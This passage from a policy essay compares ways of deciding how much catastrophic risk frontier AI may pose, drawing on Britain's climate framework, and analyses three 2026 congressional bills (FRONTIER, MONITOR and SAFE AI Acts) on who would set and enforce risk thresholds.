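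Britain uses something close to the third arrangement for climate policy. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, an independent committee recommends limits on the country's emissions for five-year periods. Ministers propose a limit, explain any departure from the advice and ask Parliament to approve the limit. An AI adviser could similarly publish its estimate of a model's danger and leave the decision to a minister. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five companies at the frontier of AI, so a minister would have time to decide on each major release personally, and voters would know whom to hold responsible.

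The fourth arrangement allows insulation without ignoring disagreement. The 100 imaginary citizens disagree about how much yearly risk to accept, but all reject a risk above 1 in 100. An independent agency could therefore enforce that limit without taking sides, while elected politicians decided whether to be stricter. Tucker's argument applies fully here, because a government that allowed a risk of 1 in 50 to please a company would break a promise that every citizen wanted it to keep.

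However, the outer limit might be too loose to make anyone feel safe, and companies might present compliance with it as proof of safety. Nobody yet knows where the limit would lie for AI. People might agree more easily on specific cases than on numbers. Hardly anyone would let a company release a model that could reliably guide an untrained person through making a pandemic virus, whatever probability of disaster they would tolerate in principle.

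### The proposals before Congress

By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three substantial proposals to regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The president can dismiss the commerce secretary, so the proposals do not create independent agencies in Tucker's sense, and his condition gives no reason to delay them. The proposals differ in who would decide how much risk is acceptable.

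The FRONTIER Act leaves most of that decision to private organisations. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the first version in July, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. Under the July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), developers would set their own risk thresholds. The largest would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards were adequate, with a report at least every six months. Safeguards would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, "taking into consideration the probability and magnitude" of both.

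With that definition, Congress would be choosing to have verifiers weigh risks against benefits instead of reducing risk as far as possible. But the definition leaves so much open that two verifiers could both follow the bill and reach opposite decisions. Suppose a model will bring benefits worth $200 billion, and both verifiers value each life at $10 million. If one simply multiplies deaths by their probability, the model passes even with a 1% chance of killing 1.9 million people. If the other gives large disasters extra weight, using the formula that American nuclear advisers proposed in 1980, those deaths count about 18 times over and the model fails easily.

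A developer could look for a more lenient verifier. The bill's main protection against this is an under secretary, appointed by the commerce secretary, who would approve each verifier's methods before licensing it. The under secretary would have to revoke the licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored the warning. But to review verifiers in this way, the under secretary would need a view about acceptable risk, and Congress would not have supplied one. The bill also gives the commerce secretary emergency authority to suspend or limit models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk. This authority would act as an outer limit, but a political appointee would enforce it, and companies and verifiers would mostly decide how much risk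 to accept within it.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, favours licensing verifiers over writing technical standards into law. This makes sense for tests, which go out of date as models improve. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the tolerated level of risk, because a 1% chance of a million deaths is as bad with next year's models as with this year's.

Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closer to the second arrangement. Private verifiers would again do the testing, but developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so a model would stay off the market if the regulator could not decide whether to approve it.

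The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, gives the government the largest role. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. In announcing the outline, Rep. Sara Jacobs argued that "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). This is also the second arrangement, with a member of the president's cabinet instead of a minister. A new president could tighten or loosen the standards without a new law from Congress.

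All three proposals would let states keep stronger rules, but the July version of FRONTIER would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models, as the Foundation for American Innovation explained. A federal minimum with room for stricter states resembles the fourth arrangement, since the whole country enforces what it agrees on and each state argues about the rest. But states can decide only part of the rest for themselves, because a model released under loose rules in one state could help someone attack another state.

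The SAFE AI Act also shows that political direction does not guarantee speed. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the Act's biggest problem. One of the delayed measures would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set bounds. The center could use this power to in effect ban fully automated AI research.

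That power would cover the pace of AI development, and Democrats and Republicans disagree more about pace than about human control of AI. Congress could keep the final vote on the bounds and let the centre recommend them.
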